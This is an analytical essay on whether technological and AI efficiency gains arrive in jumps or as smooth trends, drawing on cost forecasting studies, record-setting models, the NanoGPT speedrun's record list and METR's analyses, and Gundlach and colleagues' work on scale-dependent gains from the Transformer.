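Correlated shocks leave a mark on how forecast errors grow, which makes cost records a useful test. For their forecasts from past years, a method known as hindcasting, Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's drift and yearly volatility from the previous five changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. They then divided each error by the estimated volatility, which allowed them to pool technologies as different as transistors and beer. With independent normal shocks, a window of *m* changes and a horizon of τ years, the average squared error should be

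$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

As before, the bracket combines future shocks (τ) with the error in the estimated drift (τ²/*m*). The fraction in front allows for the error in the estimated volatility. For a five-year window, the formula gives 2.4 after one year and 200 after twenty.

To match the observed errors, which were about twice as large, Farmer and Lafond let each year's change contain part of the previous year's shock:

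$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

The value that fits is θ = 0.63, which gives neighbouring years a correlation of 0.45 and leaves more distant years uncorrelated. Over a long horizon, this correlation multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.9, which accounts for nearly all of the missing factor of two. In the running example, it would raise the standard deviation of the ten-year total from 1.0 to 1.35.

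The estimated chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 per cent when shocks are correlated, but only about 1 per cent when they are independent and have the same drift and volatility.

The source of the correlation is less clear. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and dropped eight doubtful cases, the average was only 0.27. If a random walk is recorded as yearly averages, neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.25 even when the underlying shocks are independent, and this corresponds to a θ of 0.27. Many of their series consist of yearly averages, so averaging would account for the correlation in a typical series and for a factor of 1.5 in the long-run variance. Any remaining correlation may reflect real runs of good and bad years, or slow changes in the drift that are absorbed into a single θ. They could not say whether the model was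 correctly specified.

They also ran simulations that replaced the normal shocks with shocks from Student distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, whose tail indices are 3 and 7. This raised the errors mostly at short horizons and did little at long ones, so heavy tails couldn't explain the misfit. Judging by the arithmetic, short-horizon errors seem to rise because a five-year window often contains no large shock, so the estimated volatility is too low and the next large shock is very large relative to it. At a horizon of 20 years, however, four fifths of the expected squared error comes from the estimated drift. A large shock inside the window distorts the estimated drift and also inflates the estimated volatility, so their ratio stays moderate.

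This is weaker evidence about tails than it may seem. Shocks with a tail index of 3 still have finite variance, and the simulations did not cover indices below 2, where the largest gains dominate the fluctuations. Before the division by volatility, the mean squared error grows as τ + τ²/*m* for any independent shocks with finite variance, so the growth of errors cannot be used to distinguish a lognormal from an exponential. Dividing by a volatility estimated from five numbers also by itself gives the errors a fairly heavy tail, with an index of 4, which could hide a similar tail in the shocks.

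On the other hand, the 53 series contain about 950 yearly changes. In the running example with α = 1.5, a gain larger than a normal year's total progress came once in 23 years. If the 53 technologies behaved like the example, their data should contain about 40 such gains. Farmer and Lafond's finding of little evidence for heavy tails counts against jumps that frequent, but it provides almost no evidence about jumps that come once in several centuries. Discarding the 13 technologies without significant progress also made the remaining ones look more dependable than they would have at the time.

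Their errors also shrank when they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years, by roughly the amount expected if each technology keeps its own constant pace. If the pace drifted much, older data would be misleading. But the pace varies widely between technologies, from 2 per cent a year in log terms for American milk to 84 per cent for DNA sequencing. Real technologies are therefore closer to the table's fourth row, with one pace for the whole record, than to its third.

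### Records that come in bursts

Yin and Wang's counts of records provide a different kind of evidence. Their nine domains include AI, protein structures, Formula 1, superconducting materials, biomedical prediction challenges, two data science platforms, programming contests on hard mathematical problems, and laboratory experiments in which volunteers improve a wheel. Kaggle, one of the data science platforms, supplies 85 per cent of the 6.8 million attempts, while the AI tasks have only about 27 attempts each.

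The wait until the next record, measured in attempts, has a power-law tail with an index between 1 and 2, so a few very long waits contain most of the attempts. This alone does not show that records depend on one another, because independent attempts also produce a power-law tail. After *n* independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that none of the next *w* draws sets a record is *n*/(*n* + *w*).

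Records differ from what independent draws would produce in three other ways. The variance of the number of records grows roughly as the square of the mean. The number of records grows faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is the rate for independent draws, but more slowly than the number of attempts. And the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer it tends to wait for the next one.

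To explain this, Yin and Wang treat a solution as a combination of very many components, each with a score. The solution's performance is the weighted sum of these scores. Some attempts are radical resets, which draw new scores for all components. The others are incremental refinements, which take the best solution so far and repeatedly redraw one component's score until it improves. The innovator then moves on to the next component, where improvement is easy at first.

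If *Q* attempts have failed since the last record, the chance that the current component resists another *w* attempts is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + w/Q}$$

This probability is one half when *w* = *Q*. After 10 failures, there is an even chance that success takes at least 10 more attempts, and after 1,000 failures, at least 1,000 more. Each success resets the failure count to zero, so records cluster.

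These waits have a tail index of 1, on the border where the mean becomes infinite, and the sum of *k* such waits grows as *k* ln *k*. So *n* attempts yield about *n*/ln *n* records, or roughly 145 in a thousand attempts and 72,000 in a million, compared with 7.5 and 14.4 for independent draws. The fraction of attempts that are resets drops out of the leading terms, so records grow in the same way whether resets are common or rare, as long as some attempts are refinements.

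In this model, the variance of the number of records is about *n*²/(ln *n*)³. Dividing its square root by the mean gives

$$\text{relative wobble of the count} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

which is 38 per cent after a thousand attempts and 27 per cent after a million. The 72,000 records in a million attempts thus fluctuate as much, relative to their number, as 14 independent ones would. Reducing the wobble to 10 per cent would take about 10⁴³ attempts, so in practice the count never averages out.

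The empirical variance may have a simpler explanation. If some tasks are easier than others, the standard deviation of the number of records across tasks grows in proportion to the mean, so the variance grows as the square of the mean, as in the table's row with one pace for the whole record. Pooling easy and hard tasks would also make long waits tend to follow long waits, even if each task had no memory.

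Yin and Wang have some evidence that one record does lead to another within a task. A series of programming contests switched from full openness to a format in which participants could see each other's solutions only after two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones over the same interval, which fits a process in which people refine the best visible solution. In closed data science competitions, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. (Record holders may also be better at the task, which would contribute to the gap.)

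These counts don't measure the size of the gains. In the model, each refinement improves only one of very many components, and Yin and Wang assume that resets vary by more than the combined effect of refinements. A burst of a hundred records might therefore barely raise efficiency, while a single reset could account for most of the total gain.

### Linked components

The model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) does include the size of the steps. In it, innovations depend on one another because the parts of a technology do. A design has *n* components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Changing one component also changes the costs of others, so each change affects a group of *d* components. An attempt picks a component, draws new random costs for its whole group, and keeps them only if the group's total cost falls.

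When *d* = 1, this is Muth's random search. If new costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an attempt improves a component of cost *c* with probability *c*, and an improvement halves the cost on average. The cost therefore falls by about *c*²/2 per attempt on average, so after *t* attempts it falls as 1/*t*.

For a larger group, all *d* new costs have to be low together. The chance that their sum beats the current total is proportional to that total raised to the power *d*, so halving the cost of a group of three makes the next success eight times rarer. The size of a success is still proportional to the cost. Allowing for components that are harder to improve, through a difficulty parameter γ that is 1 for the uniform draws above, the cost *c* of the whole design follows

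$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -K\,c^{\gamma d + 1} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where *K* is a constant. When γ*d* = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, a common figure in industrial records. The number of components does not affect the long-run exponent.

In most real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve through any group that contains it, and it improves most easily through the smallest. The bottleneck is the component whose smallest group is the largest, and the size of that group replaces *d* in the exponent. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components, running each 50,000 times. When four components tied for slowest, each with a smallest group of two, costs fell steadily. When one component needed a group of four and all the others could improve in groups of two or fewer,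 costs fell in irregular steps.

As the other components get cheaper, the bottleneck eventually makes up nearly the whole cost. A successful attempt on its group replaces four costs with four new ones that have a lower sum. With uniform draws, each new cost averages one fifth of the old total. The other three components soon fall further through their smaller groups, so the design ends up at about a fifth of its former cost. Each attempt on the bottleneck's group is then 5⁴, or 625, times less likely to succeed. If the cumulative number of attempts doubles every year, the cost stalls for about nine years before the next step down the staircase.

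With one bottleneck, a lucky jump leads to a long lull and a return to the trend line, as in Kortum's search through a fixed set of possibilities. Farmer and Lafond did not see this kind of negative dependence in their cost data, where neighbouring years were positively correlated and forecast errors kept growing as the horizon lengthened to 20 years. Those data cover whole industries rather than single designs, and an industry can escape a bottleneck by changing the design, which the model holds fixed. In the model, people also try changes at random and do not learn from earlier attempts.

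McNerney and colleagues proposed a direct test, calculating the bottleneck size from engineers' charts of how components interact and comparing it with the historical rate of improvement. But the difficulty γ is hard to measure separately, and because nobody records attempts, a test has to use a proxy for them, such as cumulative production, research spending or time.

The choice of proxy affects the shape of the trend. A power law in attempts gives an exponential trend over time only if attempts grow exponentially. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* derives such growth from the way ideas combine. If the ideas in a pool pair off once per period and a quarter of the pairs produce a new idea, the pool grows by 12.5 per cent per period. Interactions between components then divide the growth rate of usable ideas by *d*, so the trend is shallower but still exponential.

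### Narrow measures and broad ones

The records and bottlenecks both describe progress on narrow measures, such as one competition or one design. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured the size of steps by calendar year on similarly narrow measures in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), using 1.74 million entries for electronic components in distributors' catalogues. A capability in their study is a single specification of one type of component, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, and its frontier is the best 1 per cent of products. They counted an advance when the frontier improved by more than a factor of 1.26 between one observed year and the next.

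Among 29 closely examined capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of advance (78 per cent) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain supplied on average 79 per cent of the total log gain. The curves clearly rise in steps, but independent innovations can produce steps too. In the wider panel of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 capability-years, or 11 per cent. If each capability had an independent 11 per cent chance of advancing every year, 89 per cent of episodes would last one year. The lower observed share could reflect slight clustering, or simply differences in how often capabilities advance.

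M'Hamdi and Jeong's direct tests of timing are similarly inconclusive. As in Yin and Wang's data, an advance became a little less likely the longer a capability had gone without one. But the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.72) when compared with random shuffles within eight-year blocks, which allow for slow changes in the overall rate.

Capabilities that advance in occasional steps can add up to a smooth total. With an 11 per cent chance of an advance each year, a single capability averages 1.1 advances per decade, with a standard deviation of 1.0, or 90 per cent of the mean. For an index that averages 204 independent capabilities with equal-sized gains, the standard deviation is only about 6 per cent of the mean. The same reasoning applies to a collection of AI benchmarks, each with its own bursts and stalls, and to a design with many equally slow components.

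The averaging depends on independence between the parts, however. For *J* series with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\left(1 + (J-1)\rho\right)$$

which approaches ρσ² as *J* grows. A correlation of just 0.05 between capabilities would raise the index's ten-year wobble from 6 per cent to 21 per cent, and no number of additional capabilities could reduce it below 20 per cent. A new manufacturing process that improves many types of component at once could easily produce a correlation of that size.

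M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts provide a partial check on whether innovations depend on one another. They tried to predict advances from a capability's own history, then added twenty variables about the surrounding products, two of which described related capabilities in the same product category. With these variables, the model was about 4 percentage points less likely to rank a year with an advance above a year without one. Related capabilities therefore gave no usable early warning of each other's advances, but this test would miss a common cause that moved them all within the same year.

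## How large have single gains in AI training been?

The best itemised record of single gains in AI training comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, contains the rules and a dated list of records. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 AI chips to train a model until its average loss is at most 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

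Entrants must use the same training text but may change nearly everything else, including the network, the training procedure and the low-level code. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss meets the target. Changes that only make the same calculations run faster are exempt from this test.

On fixed hardware, training time is a fair stand-in for compute, although it also depends on how well the code uses the chips. Better use of the chips seems to have played a minor part. When the record stood at 2 minutes 20 seconds, training used 0.73 billion tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's run. On a log scale, this 13.7-fold saving accounts for 88 per cent of the speedup up to that point.

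METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The first record is Karpathy's baseline, so the other 76 are gains. Their log gains total 3.45 and average 0.045, which is close to the 0.05 in the running example, but they arrived about twice as often, at 41 a year.

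The contest has continued. In May 2026 three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds, according to one of them (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). In June an automated research system built by the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, bringing the total speed-up to 35-fold (Wang, 2026).

### Ranking the gains

Record 12, for example, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, a log gain of ln(7.2/5.03) = 0.359. The repository's published times for the first 41 records are enough to identify the ten largest gains, because METR found that no record after number 19 contributed more than 8 per cent (a log gain of 0.083), and the tenth-largest gain is 0.088.

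| Record | Date | Main changes | Minutes | Factor | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Oct 2024 | Four changes to the network | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 | 0.383 |
| 2 | Jun 2024 | Tuned step size; new encoding of word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 | 0.360 |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | FlexAttention, with much longer stretches of text | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | 0.359 |
| 9 | Nov 2024 | Extra connections and two smaller changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 | 0.275 |
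| 3 | Oct 2024 | Muon, a new rule for updating parameters | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | 0.232 |
| 6 | Oct 2024 | Muon's work spread over the GPUs | 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.16 | 0.149 |
| 4 | Oct 2024 | Improvements to Muon | 24.9 → 22.3 | 1.12 | 0.110 |
| 15 | Dec 2024 | Extra connections, faster code | 4.41 → 3.95 | 1.12 | 0.110 |
| 8 | Nov 2024 | Separate input and output tables | 12.0 → 10.8 | 1.11 | 0.105 |
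| 7 | Oct 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 | 0.088 |

The largest gain supplies 11 per cent of the total and the top ten supply 63 per cent. With the eleventh-largest gain, 0.080, as the threshold, the Hill estimator gives a tail index of

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{10}{\ln\frac{0.383}{0.080} + \ln\frac{0.360}{0.080} + \dots + \ln\frac{0.088}{0.080}} = \frac{10}{8.49} \approx 1.2$$

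The standard error is α divided by the square root of the number of gains used, which is about 0.4, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.0. Taken literally, an α in this range would mean that the gains have infinite variance.

The right-hand column shows what 76 exponential gains with the same average would typically give.

| | Speedrun | Exponential, same average |
|---|---|---|
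| Largest gain | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Share of the largest gain | 11% | 6.5% |
| Share of the top ten | 63% | 39% |
| Hill estimate from the top ten | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Number of equal gains with the same concentration | about 18 | about 38 |

A single exponential fits badly, because it would produce three or more gains as large as the third in the first table in only about four contests out of a million. A power law with an α of 1.2 also has a problem, because its largest gain would typically be 1.8 times the second-largest, and here the ratio is 1.07. The Hill estimate of α is 1.3 from the top five gains and 3.5, give or take 2, from the top three.

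### Two phases in one list

The ten largest gains are all among the first 14. If the distribution of sizes had stayed the same throughout, the chance of this would be about one in a billion. The contest therefore violates a basic condition of the compound Poisson process.

The first 18 gains, up to record 19 in January 2025, average 0.148. The next 58, up to March 2026, average 0.014, less than a tenth as much. Within each group the sizes are quite even. The ratio E[*X*²]/E[*X*]², which is 2 for an exponential distribution, is 1.6 for the first 18 gains and 1.7 for the 22 later gains with published times. In samples this small, both ratios are compatible with exponentially distributed sizes. The heavy tail in the full list therefore comes mostly from pooling two groups with very different averages.

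The distinction affects forecasts from the list. With the pooled data's α of 1.2, a log gain above 1.0 (2.7-fold) should occur about once in 150 records, or every three or four years at the contest's pace. If gain sizes remain exponentially distributed with the recent average, a gain that large would practically never happen.

METR classified the records by where each idea came from, which helps explain the change. Imported ideas, which people took directly from a paper or a library, account for a 6.7-fold speed-up. Adapted ideas, which needed significant changes, account for 3.0-fold, and inventions, which originated in the contest, for 1.6-fold. On a log scale, these are 55, 32 and 14 per cent of the total speed-up. Of the first 20 records, only Muon was an invention, but about a third of the later ones were.

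Karpathy's baseline was simple, so the first entrants could apply several years of published research in a few months. Many of their gains do measure how much a known technique helps, but they came close together only because other researchers had already developed the techniques. METR also cites two separate analyses, by Whitfill and by Gundlach, that start from the original GPT-2 of 2019 and find that compute efficiency has risen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. The contest averaged more than sixfold a year up to March 2026, so its early rate of improvement is a poor guide to the pace of the field.

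METR also rated how deep each idea was, with the help of an AI model. The ideas it classed as shallow or moderate together produced about a 21-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold, or nearly 90 per cent of the gain on a log scale. Record 12 cut the time by 30 per cent, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. So a large gain can require little insight from the person who makes it, though building the tool may have required a great deal.

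### One entry is not one innovation

A record can contain several innovations. If record 5 consisted of four equal gains, record 9 of three and record 2 of two, the top ten would supply 47 per cent of the total instead of 63. An exponential distribution would give 37 per cent. An equal split lowers concentration the most, so the true share probably lies between 47 and 63 per cent.

Some bundles include bug fixes. In January 2026, ClassicLarry submitted a change that saved 5.6 seconds (*New Record*, 2026). Giving the model information about pairs of neighbouring tokens saved 5.1 seconds, and fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced saved the other 0.5.

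A single record can also understate an innovation's gain, because that gain may be spread over several records. Muon appears in records 3, 4 and 6, whose log gains add up to 0.49, a factor of 1.63. Counted as one innovation, Muon would be the largest in the contest, with 14 per cent of the total log gain.

The size of a single gain can depend heavily on how improvements are grouped into entries. In the speedrun's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, the second entry cut the training time from a baseline of 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes by applying the smaller track's methods all at once. This 12-fold speedup is a log gain of 2.47, or 93 per cent of the track's total up to April 2025. The smaller track records mostly the same innovations as about twenty separate steps.

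### The pause of 2025

The records came unevenly. Nobody set a new one between 26 January and 24 May 2025, and by the end of May three new records had cut the time by only 1.6 per cent, so the contest seemed to be over. Two of those three, and probably the third, slightly missed the loss target, with a loss of 3.281. The organisers let them stand because the error most likely came from a change one of them had made when re-timing record 21.

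Between 13 July and 24 October, 17 records cut the NanoGPT speedrun time by 21 per cent, from 2.966 minutes to 2.345. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes most of this fall to 16 changes and gives a rough estimate of the time each saved. Ten changes to the model and its training together saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about 9. The individual savings range from 0.5 to 4 seconds, and their E[*X*²]/E[*X*]² is 1.4, so they are more even than exponentially distributed gains would be.

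The burst happened partly because more effort went into the problem, particularly from one contributor with the username classiclarryd, who set nine of the last 16 of those records. METR found that ten of the 38 contributors up to April 2026 account for 90 per cent of the total speed-up, so how often improvements arrive depends on the spare time of a few enthusiasts.

If records arrived independently at the contest's average rate, the chance that any of the 76 gaps would last at least 118 days, as this one did, would be about one in 10,000. Another gap, between records 2 and 3, lasted 120 days. Yin and Wang found similar clustering on other tasks, and changes in effort may be enough to explain it in this contest.

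### What a one per cent gain costs

Progress looks much steadier when plotted against effort. In July 2026 METR published an estimate of how much labour the records had taken. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who reported spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8 per cent. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and multiplied these estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews.

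Since record 19, each 1 per cent improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR found that this cost stayed very stable while the training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. Before record 19, a 1 per cent improvement cost about $200, mostly because others had already paid for the research.

Individual records vary far more than this average. Record 43 took its contributor five hours and gained 1.3 per cent, while record 38 took 16 hours and gained 0.3 per cent, so the first gained 14 times as much per hour. METR's AI estimates of effort are almost uncorrelated with the size of the gain. Total progress since January 2025 can still follow effort closely because these differences average out over more than 60 small gains.

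METR calls its price highly uncertain. The estimates leave out general thinking time, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year, and the work behind the papers that inspired some of the records. METR also doubts that the price would stay constant over a wider range of progress.

The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which the list does not include. Djdumpling describes the work behind a record of 0.6 seconds. The students tried about two dozen lines of work, and about a third of the ideas failed at the first screening run. Most of the new parameter-update rules they tested needed more than 1,500 steps to become effective, which was longer than the whole training run. Training on short texts first saved time at each step, but the software lost more time recompiling the model whenever the text length changed.

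The successful change added 36 adjustable numbers that control a small correction inside the network. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps without this correction would have saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss too high. The correction brought the loss to the target, but its extra calculation added about 1.1 seconds. The record's log gain was 0.007, and establishing it took ten runs of each version.

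Failed ideas add nothing to the sum, so they do not bias the sizes of the successful gains, but they make it hard to infer how likely the next attempt is to work. Each gain must also be distinguished from random variation, which probably removes some very small gains from the list and makes the remaining sizes look slightly more even.

### What AI agents have added

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR classed all four as shallow or moderate. The only one with a published time, record 32, has a log gain of 0.012 and bundles several changes. METR cautions that recent records by humans look much the same, and nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the agents' records or how much compute they took.

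METR had six models try to improve on record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds, giving each up to $10,000 and 32 GPUs. It then reran their solutions to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 had gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which METR compares to one or two human contributions. Claude Opus 4.8's best idea was to give the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas good enough to merge, but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

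The company Prime Intellect found something similar when it had agents autonomously run about 10,000 experiments on a version of the speedrun. The agents were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving.

Recursive's system did better, with a gain of about 3 per cent from a single record in June 2026. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a loop that proposes an idea, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next one. At least 17 of the human gains were larger. So far, agents have contributed to the steady accumulation of small gains but have not produced a jump.

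### Do the gains carry over to large models?

Large developers care about models thousands of times bigger than the one in the speedrun, which has 124 million parameters. A trick that exploits a peculiarity of such a small model may be useless to them, and the repository's notes list a cap on the model's output scores as one trick that is unlikely to scale.

The available comparisons suggest that much of the speed-up carries over to larger models, at least those of moderate size. On the 350-million-parameter track, the transferred methods gave a 12-fold speed-up, compared with 15-fold on the smaller model at that date. In another test, the organisers scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the GPT-2 model of the same size on a common-sense text-completion test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. The small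 model's speed-up at the time was about 3.5-fold.

Other projects have also used some of the speedrun's ideas. METR reports that the developers of two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, his later project for training small models cheaply, came from the speedrun.

The contest could also understate innovations whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the largest ones, because a run lasting a minute and a half will show little of that advantage. The contest also started from a transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, so its gains don't include the invention of the transformer itself. Its entrants improve parts of an existing design, and the share of training time each part takes limits how much they can save. A new design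 would have to beat code that dozens of people have tuned for two years, on a model small enough to train in under two minutes. The absence of large gains since 2024 is therefore good evidence about improvements to an existing design, but weak evidence about replacements of the whole method.

### Two checks from larger models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish the size of their gains, but Amodei gave rough figures in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. Small ones of about 1.2-fold are frequent, medium ones of about 2-fold occur sometimes, and very large ones of about 10-fold occur once in a while.

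In log gains, his small, medium and very large sizes are 0.18, 0.69 and 2.3. Only five of the speedrun's 76 gains reach his small size, the last of them in November 2024, and none reaches the medium one. At the 4-fold yearly pace he guessed in the same essay, each very large gain would equal 20 months of progress.

Amodei's wording fits a heavy tail better than an exponential one. Suppose log gains follow a power law with an α of 1.5. Gains of 2-fold or more are then 7.4 times rarer than gains of 1.2-fold or more, and gains of 10-fold or more are 6 times rarer than those of 2-fold or more. An exponential distribution with the same first ratio makes 10-fold gains about 550 times rarer than 2-fold ones, so a company that found two 2-fold gains a year would find a 10-fold one about once in nearly three centuries. But Amodei gave no counts, and his sizes are round numbers. Some of his 10-fold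 gains may be bundles like the second track's first jump, and it is unclear whether he would count a change in the choice of training data as one gain or many.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that about half of them could have been developed with no more than eight H100 GPUs, the same hardware as the speedrun, so small-scale experiments are more relevant to large models than the difference in size suggests.

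The catalogue lists innovations but doesn't measure their gains. If its 36 innovations had together produced a log gain of 10, as large as the one Ho and colleagues calculated for 2014 to 2023, their average gain would be 0.28, a factor of 1.3. That is six times the speedrun's average and larger than all but three of its gains. More than 36 innovations probably contributed, because the catalogue omits methods that developers kept secret and methods that later ones replaced.

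## Can a few innovations also make a smooth curve?

The smooth trends described so far came from averaging over many innovations. A single innovation can also produce a smooth trend if its advantage grows with the amount of computation. Each time developers train a larger model, they gain more from the same innovation, so measured efficiency keeps rising even if nobody invents anything new.

### One invention, one straight line

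Let *C* be the compute of a training run that uses the new method, and let *f* be the factor by which the old method would need more compute to match it. Suppose *f* is a power of *C*, and developers increase *C* exponentially at a rate *r*:

$$f(C) = k\,C^{\beta}, \qquad C(t) = C_0\,e^{rt}$$

$$\ln f(C(t)) = \left(\ln k + \beta \ln C_0\right) + \beta r\,t$$

The log gain grows linearly in time with slope β*r*. Its fluctuations are β times those of log compute, so it grows as steadily as developers' budgets. The compute-equivalent gain defined earlier uses the compute of the old method's run, which changes β but not the argument.

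A power is the natural form for *f* because of how loss depends on compute. Text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor *L*₀ under the loss. Above that floor, the loss falls roughly as *A* times *C* to the power −*a* for the old method and *A*′ times *C* to the power −*b* for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$A\,(fC)^{-a} = A'\,C^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

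If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and *f* is constant, as assumed in the sums of the earlier sections. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain is scale-dependent and grows with compute.

### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested this idea on language models in a paper that first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuned the step size for every variant, and recorded how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of the variants could reach.

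| Change | Factor | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 | 0.63 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for updating parameters | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 | 0.09 |
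| Different schedules for the step size | under 1.05 | under 0.05 |

No single change doubles efficiency. If the changes' separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older kind of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts are designed for a modern engine, so anyone who judged the modern engine by that experiment would overrate it.

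The size of the overlap is less certain than its existence. For the four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55-fold, but the fitted curves give only 1.33-fold. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7-fold, so most of the overlap disappears.

Even when innovations overlap, their log gains add up exactly to the total if each gain is measured on top of the innovations adopted before it, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Ablation results aren't measured this way, so adding up their logarithms will usually overstate the total.

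### Two changes that grow with scale

The older network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language models before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer compares each token directly with those before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. They then fitted a power law to each family's best results. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia GPU.

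The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A "retro" Transformer, with the post-2017 improvements removed, had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the change in slope came with the Transformer itself. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

With these exponents, the formula gives β = 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about six times larger. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which makes *r* 1.41 and the slope β*r* about 0.55. The Transformer, invented in 2017, would then alone add as much log gain every year as eleven average innovations in the running example.

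Extrapolating their curves, they estimate that the Transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they assume a typical notable model used in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gain even if developers divide the compute badly between model size and amount of text.

The second scale-dependent change is how compute is divided between parameters and training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended using most additional compute for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained Chinchilla, showed that parameters and training text should grow in about equal proportion. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the 2020 advice, but 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the 2022 advice.

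The compute saved by following the newer advice depends on the budget. The loss formula gives a saving of about 1.0-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2-fold at 10²⁰, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. This gain also grows without any further invention, though it isn't exactly a power of compute because the formula's two exponents differ.

| Source of gain, 2023 compute | Factor | Log gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
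| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.9 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Everything else they include | 2.6 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.1 | 100% |

The last group contains the overlapping small improvements and a 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The 2-fold figure comes from the literature. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total log gain. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the whole period might be about 20-fold.

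### Progress against which baseline?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. They take a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

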